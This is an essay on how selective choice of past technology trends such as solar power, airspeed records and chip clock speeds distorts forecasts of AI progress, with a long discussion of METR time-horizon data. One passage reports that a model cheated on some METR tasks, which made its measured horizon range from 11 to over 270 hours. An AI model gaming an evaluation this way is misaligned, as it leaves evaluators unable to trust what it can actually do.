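# Selection effects in choosing past technology trends as reference cases for AI

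## How the choice of past cases can mislead

People who forecast how far artificial intelligence (AI) will go often argue from the history of other technologies. Some measures of AI ability have climbed steeply for years, and nobody knows how much longer they will climb, so forecasters look for older graphs that once had the same shape and check what happened next. Their forecasts then depend heavily on which graphs they pick.

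In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander chose solar power as his past case, which had outgrown its official forecasts year after year. Sigmoids are S-shaped curves that start out roughly exponential and flatten toward a ceiling. Alexander argued that a trend that must eventually flatten need not do so when an analyst expects it to, and that anyone who thinks AI will stall short of some alarming level should give an argument for it. Two years earlier, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had chosen aircraft, whose speeds stopped rising in the 1970s. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warned that a trendline does not show when it is about to flatten. They saw "virtually no chance" that making language models bigger would by itself lead to AI that can do any valuable job as well as a person.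 Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, also used aircraft, asking whether language models will likewise reach a point where further improvement costs more than it is worth.

Solar power and aircraft are both used here as a *reference case*, a past technology cited as a guide to how AI will develop. A *reference class* is the whole set of past cases from which someone takes a rate or a typical outcome, such as the share of trends that lasted another ten years. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that forecasters correct their own judgment by looking at how similar cases turned out. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) applies their procedure to company sales and faces a persistent problem with it. A class limited to very close matches is too small to be informative,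 while a looser one includes many cases that have little to do with the question.

Forecasts of technology come in two broad kinds. A *trend extrapolation* continues the past rate of change by a fixed rule, for example "costs fall 10% a year". An *expert forecast* rests on people's judgment, whether they publish it, give it in a survey or build it into an agency's outlook. Either kind can have a *forecast bias*, meaning that its errors tend to fall on one side. Large errors alone don't amount to bias. A forecaster who is far too high one year and equally far too low the next has big errors and no particular lean, whereas forecasts of nuclear power costs in the US ran too low for several decades, by about a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* (The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*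 (2010) uses "forecasting bias" in another sense, for gaps in a forecaster's data or methods.)

People disagree about which past cases should count. Some would count the trends that beat their forecasts, because observers so often predict a trend's end too early. Others would count the trends that stopped, because even a steep trend can hit a physical limit or lose commercial interest. Others, such as Farmer and Lafond, would drop hand-picked examples and use the whole record, drawing on collections such as the Performance Curve Database, which holds cost and production series for dozens of technologies. Still others would count none of them, because how far AI goes depends on its own drivers (chips, data, money, research ideas). These positions overlap. Alexander, for example, thinks the best forecast comes from understanding the process behind a trend, and would use a default rule only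 when that understanding is insufficient.

### Selection on the outcome

People remember the trends in solar power and aircraft speed because of how they turned out. Choosing cases for that reason is *selection on the outcome*, and it distorts any rate computed from those cases. Simple algebra gives the size of the distortion.

Let p be the true share of past technology trends that beat their forecasts. Let a be the chance that people arguing about AI cite a trend of that kind, and b the chance that they cite any other trend. Of all past trends, a fraction pa beat their forecasts and turn up in the argument, and a fraction (1 − p)b turn up without having beaten them. The share of forecast-beaters among the cited cases is therefore

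pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose people cite 20% of the past trends that beat their forecasts (a = 0.20) and 2% of those that didn't (b = 0.02). If 300 of 1,000 past trends beat their forecasts, people cite 60 of those 300 and 14 of the other 700, so trends that beat their forecasts make up 81% of cited cases but only 30% of all cases. If 500 of the 1,000 beat their forecasts, people cite 100 of them and 10 of the others, and the share among cited cases is 91%. A reader who sees only the cited cases would find about two exceptions in every eleven in the first history and one in eleven in the second. That difference gives the reader very little basis for telling whether 30% or 50% of all the trends beat their forecasts.

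| True share that beat forecasts (p) | Share among cited cases, a = 0.20, b = 0.02 | Share among cited cases, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 100% |
| 30% | 81% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 70% | 96% | 100% |

Adding more examples helps less than one would hope. If someone drew five trends at random and all five had beaten their forecasts, that result would be about thirteen times as probable if 50% of all trends beat their forecasts as it would be if 30% did. If the five were instead cases cited in an argument, the same result would be less than twice as probable under 50% as under 30%.

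A reader who knew a and b could correct for selective citing. Selective citing multiplies the true odds by a/b, which is ten in this example, so dividing the cited odds by ten recovers the true odds. But nobody knows the ratio, and the result is sensitive to it. A cited share of 81% fits a true share of 46% if the ratio is five, and 18% if it is twenty.

When b = 0, the formula reduces to pa/pa, which equals 1 for every p above zero, so the make-up of the list carries no information about p. Alexander's post contains an example, the "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", which has entries for birth rates, solar power and AI itself. It includes only cases in which someone wrongly expected a curve to flatten. A list of famous plateaus has the opposite problem because a is zero, which makes the share of forecast-beaters zero for every p below one. A reader might learn something from the number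 of entries, but only by also knowing how many trends there were to search and how hard the compiler had looked.

A large gap between a and b can arise without anyone cheating. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on the testing of new drugs, models the chance that a molecule's result reaches the archive by multiplying the chances of passing each stage of testing by the chance that someone reports the result. Such selection can make it impossible to work out the true outcomes from the archive alone. A technology trend also passes through stages, since someone has to measure it, someone has to preserve the series, and a writer has to remember it. If each step favors trends that beat their forecasts by a little over two to one, the three together favor them by ten to one.

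AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in past technologies to help judge whether AI might jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 37 trends and ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. About 32% of the trends contained at least one such event. The researchers had gathered candidates by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the sample is likely to be "heavily skewed" toward large jumps.

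*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, began instead with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not chosen them with jumps in mind. The post's author judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had seen a big jump and guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 (8%). With 32% and 8%, the formula implies that AI Impacts was about five times as likely to pick up a case with a jump as a case without. The 8% is uncertain because it rests on one person's reading of Wikipedia articles and counts whole technologies, where AI Impacts counted single measures. The guessed third has some support, because AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the technologies that the post listed as plausible big jumps and had confirmed three. If AI Impacts had no argument to win and still ended up anywhere near a factor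 of five, a factor of ten is not excessive for people who do have one.

Choosing cases by their outcome distorts explanations as well as estimates of rates. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested a claim then popular among scholars of economic development, that weak labor unions help a poor country grow. The scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and kept labor under control. When Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labor repression, the link disappeared. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, the slope ran slightly opposite to the claim, and slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones. Anyone who lists what solar panels and computer chips have in common, and concludes that those features keep a trend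 going, makes the same mistake, because they haven't counted the trends that had those features and stopped.

Geddes also found a less obvious version of this problem. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to explain more than half of the variation in growth. But East Asia grew by 5.2% a year between 1960 and 1982, against 2.2% for Latin America, so a scholar who studied only East Asia was in effect selecting for high growth. Taking all of one's precedents for AI from computing could similarly select for fast improvement. Many technologies improve exponentially, as Farmer and Lafond note, but most do so much more slowly than computer hardware.

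The charge of selection bias can be overused. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, observe that disputes about it tend to stall because the two sides have never agreed on what the outcome is or which cases belong in the comparison. AI has already improved quickly for years. A researcher can legitimately gather every technology that had done so by a certain date and then look at what followed, because this selects on the past and leaves the outcome open. Bias arises when the researcher chooses technologies based on what followed.

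### What a single example can prove

The value of a hand-picked case depends on the claim it is used to support. The solar power trend kept going after experts expected it to flatten, which disproves the claim that no trend ever does so, even if someone went looking for a counterexample. But it is very little evidence for or against the claim that trends usually keep going in this way.

In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed an argument circulating online that AI will turn out fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out fine. He found it absurd, then noticed that he had liked a very similar argument from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell tells the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Russell uses it to argue that people should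 be slow to call superintelligent AI impossible. Alexander concluded that an example of this kind can weaken absolute certainty, which few people profess anyway, but does little more. To get from coffee to "worries about new things are usually overblown", a person would have to show that false alarms outnumber ignored warnings, such as those about tobacco and leaded gasoline. He admitted that almost nobody does this count and that insisting on it would rule out most public argument.

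His most useful suggestion is to ask how the speaker chose the example. If someone looking for reasons why Russia will win a war reports that Russia has good tanks, the listener learns only that Russia is ahead in at least one of the hundred things that matter in war, which the listener would have assumed anyway. If the speaker had picked one of the hundred at random, the same report should make the listener slightly more confident that Russia will win.

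By this standard, the arguments about solar power and aircraft are better than the use people make of them. Alexander's stated moral is that a trend need not flatten at the moment someone analyzes it, and the examples in his Hall of Fame are enough to show this. To estimate how long AI's own trend should last, he uses a separate rule of thumb instead of the list. Narayanan and Kapoor need only an example or two to show that a trend can stop without warning, and they give two, aircraft speeds and processor clock speeds. But they do so under a heading that calls trend extrapolation "baseless speculation", and two famous plateaus can't support a judgment about how well extrapolation works in general.

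Drawing cases at random would remove the selection effect, but Seawright and Gerring (2008) warn in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that very small random samples are likely to cause serious problems. For example, if 30% of trends beat their forecasts, a random sample of five will include no such trends about one time in six.

### Other ways the record gets skewed

*Survivorship bias* is the distortion that arises when failed or abandoned technologies leave no data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) repeats the usual origin story, in which the statistician Abraham Wald studied damage to wartime aircraft and the planes that mattered most were the ones that had not come back. Mutual funds are a clearer example. An investor who averages the returns of all funds that have a price both today and five years ago leaves out every fund that closed in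 between, and those were mostly the bad ones. *The Perils of Advocacy* (2023) cites an estimate that omitting closed funds raised the measured performance of US stock funds between 1993 and 2006 by 1.57 percentage points, enough to make funds that trailed a passive benchmark appear to beat it.

Survivorship bias, unlike selection on the outcome, doesn't require a researcher to choose anything. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, point out that studies of "all countries" involve no deliberate selection but still mislead if some kinds of country are more likely than others to survive long enough to be in the data. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) draws on 2,062 public investment projects and acknowledges that proposals nobody carried out can't appear among them. If governments build whatever looks best on paper, the projects on record will tend to be those with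 overly favorable estimates, even if every estimate was made honestly.

*Choosing the metric after the fact* means picking a measure of progress after seeing how the various measures turned out. Computer chips are the standard example. According to *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI*, the number of transistors that manufacturers could pack into a given space followed its predicted path until the 2010s, while energy use per computation and cost per transistor kept improving. A writer can therefore accurately cite chips as a trend that stopped or as one that continued. Most technologies allow a similar choice. AI Impacts lists eight possible measures for the cotton gin alone, from cotton cleaned per worker per day to the number of injuries. If each measure had an independent one-in-five chance of showing a plateau, there would be an 83% chance of finding at least one. Measures of the same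 machine move together to some extent, so the real figure would be lower. The same problem affects judgments about current AI progress. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in December 2024 that reasonable people could disagree about whether progress had already slowed, because "capability" depends so heavily on how one measures it.

*Choosing the start date* has a similar effect. AI Impacts gives the example of a trend that is flat from 1900 to 1967 and then turns steep. Suppose it gains one unit a year from 1967 on. An analyst in 1992 who measures from 1967 finds a rate of one unit a year, so a gain of one unit the next year looks ordinary. Measuring from 1900 gives an average of about a quarter of a unit a year, so the same gain looks like nearly four years of progress. AI Impacts left such choices to the researchers' judgment.

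The end date matters just as much. In a study whose data stopped in 1961, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that Chile was at last learning to control its inflation. Inflation had been 33% in 1959, 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found that the low inflation of 1960 and 1961 was a brief exception.

Finally, *long and extreme trends are easier to see*. If equal numbers of trends last 10 years and 40 years, and new ones start at a steady rate, the 40-year trends make up 80% of those running at any given moment, because each lasts longer. An observer who averages the lifetimes of the trends in progress will get 34 years, although the average over all trends is 25. Large changes are also easier to notice. Farmer and Lafond put three energy technologies on one chart. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and the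 cost of nuclear electricity rose two- or threefold. The price of coal fluctuated within a factor of about three for 150 years and showed no long-term trend, so people have little reason to mention it.

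## The case for citing trends that beat their forecasts

People who doubt that AI will get much further often say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees that no process can grow forever and that AI progress could flatten too, but he objects that the slogan doesn't help predict when growth will slow. It was already true of solar power in 2005, and it wouldn't have helped anyone predict how much solar the world would install over the next fifteen years.

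Turning the slogan into a forecast requires adding a date. Alexander lists three cases in which forecasters chose a date that was too early.

Birth rates are one example. Alexander shows a chart comparing a falling birth rate with United Nations projections made in different years. Every projection has the decline slowing, but the actual rate keeps dropping at a steady pace. He adds that South Korea's rate may finally have flattened in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile are still falling.

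The solar case comes from the *World Energy Outlook*, a yearly report by the International Energy Agency, which Alexander's post misnames the "World Energy Organization". A. E. Hoekstra compared the report's successive projections with actual solar installations. Year after year, the agency expected installations to level off or even decline, but they kept growing.

Alexander leads with an S-curve that a team at the Wharton business school fitted in early 2026 to a well-known measure of AI ability.

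### What three cases can support

Any one of these cases is enough to support Alexander's modest claim that a trend which must eventually bend won't necessarily do so when an analyst looks at it. A critic could reject birth rates because they aren't a technology, and the Wharton curve because it is so recent, and solar power alone would still support the claim.

But a list of failed plateau predictions leaves out the ones that came true, so it can't support stronger claims, such as that these predictions are usually wrong or that a prediction of a plateau in AI is probably wrong.

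Alexander's charts show that a serious institution can miss in the same direction for years, even though it sees the results of its earlier forecasts. The UN and the International Energy Agency publish forecasts on a schedule, and the charts include many of them, so he hasn't simply picked each institution's worst year. If the errors had been random, some projections should have been too high and others too low. But Alexander picked these two institutions because their forecasts had kept missing in the same direction, so their record can't show how common such errors are.

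A long run of failed forecasts can also look like more evidence than it is. Suppose analysts predict that each of ten trends will flatten within a year, and repeat each prediction every year until it comes true. Nine of the trends flatten in the first year and the tenth flattens in its twentieth. The analysts got 19 of their 29 predictions wrong, or about two-thirds, even though nine of the ten trends flattened when they first said they would. All 19 failures come from the one trend that people will remember.

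### The S-curve fitted to AI task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can do. It mostly pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time at which METR's fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was around 50 minutes.

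The Wharton team argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth. The team fitted an S-curve to the time horizons and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed. A standard S-curve reaches its inflection point at half its final height, and the best models in METR's data then had horizons of five or six hours. A curve that passed close to those models and was already beyond its inflection point would therefore level off at roughly twelve hours or less.

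The Wharton team and METR disagreed partly because they measured fit differently. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The Wharton team fitted its S-curve by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself. Missing a five-hour model by one hour then counts 144 times as much as missing a five-minute model by five minutes, so the few newest models largely determine the curve. The team acknowledged that the different methods made a direct comparison unfair. METR rejects S-curves for these data because it sees no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early part of such a curve can change its ceiling enormously.

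The team also built a more elaborate model, which multiplies base ability by reasoning ability. Developers had improved base ability mainly by using more data and larger models, and they improve reasoning ability through further training on reasoning tasks. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so total growth slows as either one levels off and stops when both have. In this model, reasoning had driven most of the gains of the previous two years and would soon level off. The model's projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and flattened after that.

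The Wharton team hedged more than Alexander's account suggests. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They had checked their models only against the data used to fit them, and those models had more adjustable parameters than METR's.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
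|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

The next model released after the analysis was weak evidence on its own, though Alexander's post presents it as having settled the matter. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the previous record, but the low end of its interval was below the central estimate for GPT-5.2. The estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which followed, were about six hours, and a skeptic who cited only those two could have reported a plateau. METR's trend follows the best model at each date, so weaker releases don't break it, although the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to be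 too high. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview was better evidence, because its central estimate was well above twelve hours.

By May 2026, when Alexander wrote, the evidence was therefore against the simple S-curve. But Alexander announced the result too early to test the two-component model, whose predictions for the months before July were nearly the same as those of METR's exponential.

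The measurements then became less reliable. METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert, METR got a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours when it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and it endorsed none of these figures. Someone could therefore have cited the same test as evidence of either a plateau or explosive growth, depending on which figure they chose.

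In November, METR published a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests included much longer tasks, and the exponential growth had continued on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

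A 40-hour work week is more than three times the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. Extrapolating the trend did far better. METR's earlier data gave a doubling time of about 129 days for recent years, and extending that from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours in November 2025 gives about 35 hours a year later. The match is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the plateau that the two-component model projected for the second half of 2026 hasn't appeared either.

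ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all the horizons alike doesn't make the S-curve more credible, since it would move the curve's ceiling along with the later results. It might matter more if METR timed stronger programmers on its harder tasks, because the doubling time itself could then be wrong. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this.

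Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through much of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which may have made that year's progress look faster than it was. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty, as far as the 228 tasks can show, so this flaw doesn't explain the growth that followed the Wharton paper.

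### One method after another

Defenders of trend extrapolation have an explanation for why well-informed people keep predicting a flattening too early. These critics correctly see that the method driving a trend is nearing its limits and conclude that the trend is too, but then engineers switch to a different method. Even a careful analyst will find more obstacles than ways around them, because anyone can study the limits of a method already in use, but its replacement may not exist yet.

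As Alexander understands it, the curve of airspeed records combines three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Before the records stopped rising, each generation improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. He sees something similar in AI, where researchers have repeatedly overcome predicted shortages of training data by inventing new ways to generate it. He doesn't claim to know how long they can keep doing so.

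The Wharton team's two-component model is based on the same idea. Reasoning gave the trend a second source of growth on top of base ability, and the team assumed that nothing comparable would follow. They wrote that progress would plateau without another significant breakthrough, and that one would need knowledge of the field to judge whether to expect one.

Alexander and the Wharton team disagree mainly about what to assume when nobody can see the next method, and less about how progress works. The team assumes in its model that there won't be one, while Alexander extends the exponential on the assumption that one will arrive in time. He defends this default with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifetime will last about as long again as it has already lasted. Fitting a curve to past scores can't show which assumption is right, because the next method hasn't affected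 those scores.

Even if progress does consist of one S-curve after another, a good objection to the successive-methods story is that it gives no way to predict how long the flat stretches between curves will be. Funding for AI research and interest in it were low during the AI winters, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. Chess programs kept getting stronger through both, so whether there was a gap even in these periods depends on what one measures.

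The story can also explain any outcome after the fact, because continued growth can be credited to a new method and a stall to the lack of one. A defender of the Wharton paper could say that a breakthrough kept the trend going in 2026, and could cite AI doing research on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR report on Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research on AI. That would put a new source of growth at about the time when the old one was due to fade in the Wharton model. But the report covers one company and is heavily redacted, and the story is hard to test if breakthroughs are identified only after the result is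 known.

In a fairer test, someone names the method, its limit and a date in advance. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, comes close. It reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, would by then take up a sizable share of computing budgets. In November 2026 horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared, but the forecast has another year to run. However it turns out, it will be a more informative case than anything in the Hall of Fame, because a reader can add it to the record now, without knowing the result.

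### Forecasts of AI that were too low, and some that were too high

Some writers now draw their examples from AI's own record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) uses one of her own forecasts. In January 2026 she calculated that the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central guess to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. By early March, after METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, though she didn't take METR's number literally. If the November report of about a work week is right, the outcome is already near the top of her range.

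Cotra's miss differs from the ones on Alexander's list because she expected exponential growth rather than a flattening, and the growth was faster than she expected. Both kinds of miss count as a trend beating its forecast, but only a wrongly predicted flattening is evidence about whether people call the end of trends too soon. Cotra's miss shows that extrapolating a trend can also produce forecasts that are too low.

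A forecast can also be too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He used the stricter 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For matched models, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, were more than a hundred times too high. For the best models on September 1, Naam reconstructed an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from the METR trend, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

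Naam blames the way benchmark tasks are selected, rather than which technologies people remember. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, so their tests leave out much of the messiness of real work. METR's November results fit this explanation. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

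Naam's ratios are open to dispute. He had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's hours, and critics have questioned that index and asked whether some of the companies' internal tasks were impossible. But a gap of thirtyfold or more leaves a lot of room for error. AI exceeded the ceiling implied by the Wharton team's S-curve on software tasks with checkable answers, but the forecasts that extended METR's trend have so far been far too high for the work that OpenAI and Google actually give it.

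## The case for citing trends that stopped

In *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, argues that computer chips have given people a false idea of how fast technology improves. Chip density had come to double about every 18 months, but most of the other rates he gives are between 1.5% and 3% a year, so a doubling takes more than twenty years. US corn yields had risen 2% a year since 1950, the energy needed to make a ton of steel had fallen 1.7% a year over much the same period, and indoor lighting had become 2.6% more efficient each year since 1881. Kay's *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) had likewise blamed one exceptional sector, electronics, for people's exaggerated sense of the pace of change.

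Most of Smil's examples are weak evidence about AI, because they were always slow and they haven't stopped. AI is already improving quickly, so a forecaster needs to know what happens to fast trends. Smil's one example of a fast trend that ended is the speed of intercontinental travel. It rose from about 35 km/h for ocean liners in 1900 to 885 km/h for the Boeing 707 in 1958, or 5.6% a year, and has barely changed since. *Why the future is not quite what it used to be* (Kay 2004) points out that an aviator of 1934 could not have imagined the Boeing 747 of 1969, yet Boeing was still making 747s 35 years later.

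A stronger argument is that engineers take the cheap gains first. Each further gain costs more and is often worth less, until whoever is paying decides to stop. People who have known only the rapid phase may treat it as a law. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* cites an estimate that the research effort behind chip progress grew about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) applies the point to AI, where visible gains require exponentially growing inputs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called the scaling of language models "ultimately a business decision". They noted in 2024 that developers already favored smaller models, because cost was limiting many uses that existing models could handle.

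Some writers have named the limit they expect AI to hit. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in Fortune (2025) of gains from scaling, "I always knew it couldn't last forever". He first raised the concern in March 2022, in an article titled "Deep learning is hitting a wall". METR's time horizons have grown steeply since then. Marcus's defense is that benchmarks don't capture genuine comprehension, but this makes his prediction of a wall hard to test until someone says how to measure comprehension.

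80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* argues that the gains from longer thinking were a one-off that couldn't continue into 2026 and 2027, because developers could raise the time a model spends thinking from nothing to a minute, but the world lacks the chips to make ten or a hundred minutes routine. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, as one would expect while a one-off gain lasted. But time horizons were still doubling every few months in November 2026. Either longer thinking could produce larger gains than the argument allowed, or something else was now driving progress.

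### Aircraft speed

In September 1923 the airspeed record was 236 mph (380 km/h). Sunday Magazine's *325 Miles an Hour by Air Predicted* recounts that some people then saw no limit to airspeed, while others put the maximum for existing types of airplane at 325 mph (523 km/h). A British seaplane flew faster than that in 1929. In June 1936 *Speed of the Future* reported another "ultimate limit", given by the American research director George W. Lewis for airplanes with the wing designs of the day.

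Both limits applied to existing designs, and piston engines did come close to a ceiling. Their speed record rose only from 755 km/h in 1939 to 855 km/h in 2017. The overall record kept rising because jets took over.

| Date | Aircraft | Record (km/h) | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 (piston) | 755 | |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor (jet) | 976 | 4.0% |
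| October 1953 | F-100 Super Sabre (jet) | 1,215 | 2.8% |
| July 1962 | Mikoyan Ye-166 (jet) | 2,681 | 9.5% |
| May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A (jet) | 3,332 | 8.0% |
| July 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 (jet) | 3,530 | 0.5% |

An analyst in 1965 would have seen little sign that growth in the airspeed record was about to slow. The record had grown by about 6.5% a year since 1945, and faster in the second decade than in the first. At that rate, airplanes would have passed the speed needed to leave Earth in about 2005. Instead, the record rose only another 6% and has stood since 1976.

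The abrupt end of growth in the airspeed record fits poorly with the Wharton team's model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). A forecaster who waited for that growth to slow in steps, as successive S-curves leveled off, would have recognized the end too late.

People could also build aircraft much faster than the 3,530 km/h plateau. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls it the limit of ramjets, but the SR-71 flew on turbojets, and the rocket-powered X-15 had reached twice that speed in 1967. However, the X-15 had very little range, and Air & Space's *Today’s Hypersonic Weapons Could Lead to Tomorrow’s Mach 5 Airliners* explains that rockets are impractical for aircraft that have to fly far.

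Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* traces the end of the trend to three American projects, all meant to make flight at Mach 3 (three times the speed of sound) routine. In 1959 the White House cut a planned fleet of 62 B-70 bombers to a single prototype, mainly because missiles were competing for the money. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara then refused to spend the money Congress had approved for a fighter version of the SR-71, and had the tooling scrapped. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against a supersonic airliner, after a dispute over its cost, noise and effect on the ozone layer. All three projects were expensive because shock waves add drag and air friction heats the aircraft. The SR-71 reached more than 600°F (about 315°C), too hot for aluminum, so Lockheed had to learn to work with titanium.

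Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* puts more blame on the US ban on supersonic flight over land. Boom wants to sell supersonic aircraft, so it has an interest in that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the fastest aircraft are military and that the ban never applied to them.

Few people in the industry expected this. According to AirVectors, the manufacturer Douglas published a study in 1961 for a Mach 3 airliner that could fly by 1970, and forecast a market for hundreds. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* reports that the US aviation regulator predicted sales of up to 500 supersonic airliners by 1990.

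Supersonic airliners had informed doubters. Lundberg (1962) argued that the planes came close to a "worthwhile cutoff speed", beyond which passengers gain too little from going faster. Arithmetic supports his argument. On a 6,000 km flight, going from 500 to 1,000 km/h saves six hours, the next doubling saves three, and the one after that saves an hour and a half. Senator William Proxmire asked why banks weren't lending the money if the airliner was going to be so profitable. But neither supporters nor doubters foresaw the rise in oil prices that later counted most heavily against supersonic travel, because the price had been steady since 1947.

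Alexander thinks a smart engineer and a smart economist together could have predicted the plateau. That seems about right for airliners. To predict the record, they would also have had to foresee how far missiles would displace fast bombers and what McNamara would do about fighters. Technical caution alone was a poor guide. Boeing's engineers distrusted a new way of getting lift from shock waves, and Boeing lost the B-70 contract to a company that used it.

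### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it completes each second. omid-sar's *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress* describes how an engineer in the 1990s could assume that a smaller transistor would run faster and use less power. Intel expected the design behind its Pentium 4 processor to reach about 10 gigahertz (GHz). But in 2004 it cancelled a planned 4 GHz version, and clock speeds then stayed at around 3 to 4 GHz.

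A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its clock speed. When engineers made a transistor 30% smaller in each dimension, they could also cut capacitance and voltage by 30% and run it 40% faster. Each transistor then used half the power (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5) and took up half the area, so the heat from each square centimeter stayed the same. By about 2005 they could no longer lower the voltage much, because too much current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink and speedup leave power per transistor unchanged (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1) but still halve its area, so the heat from each square centimeter doubles.

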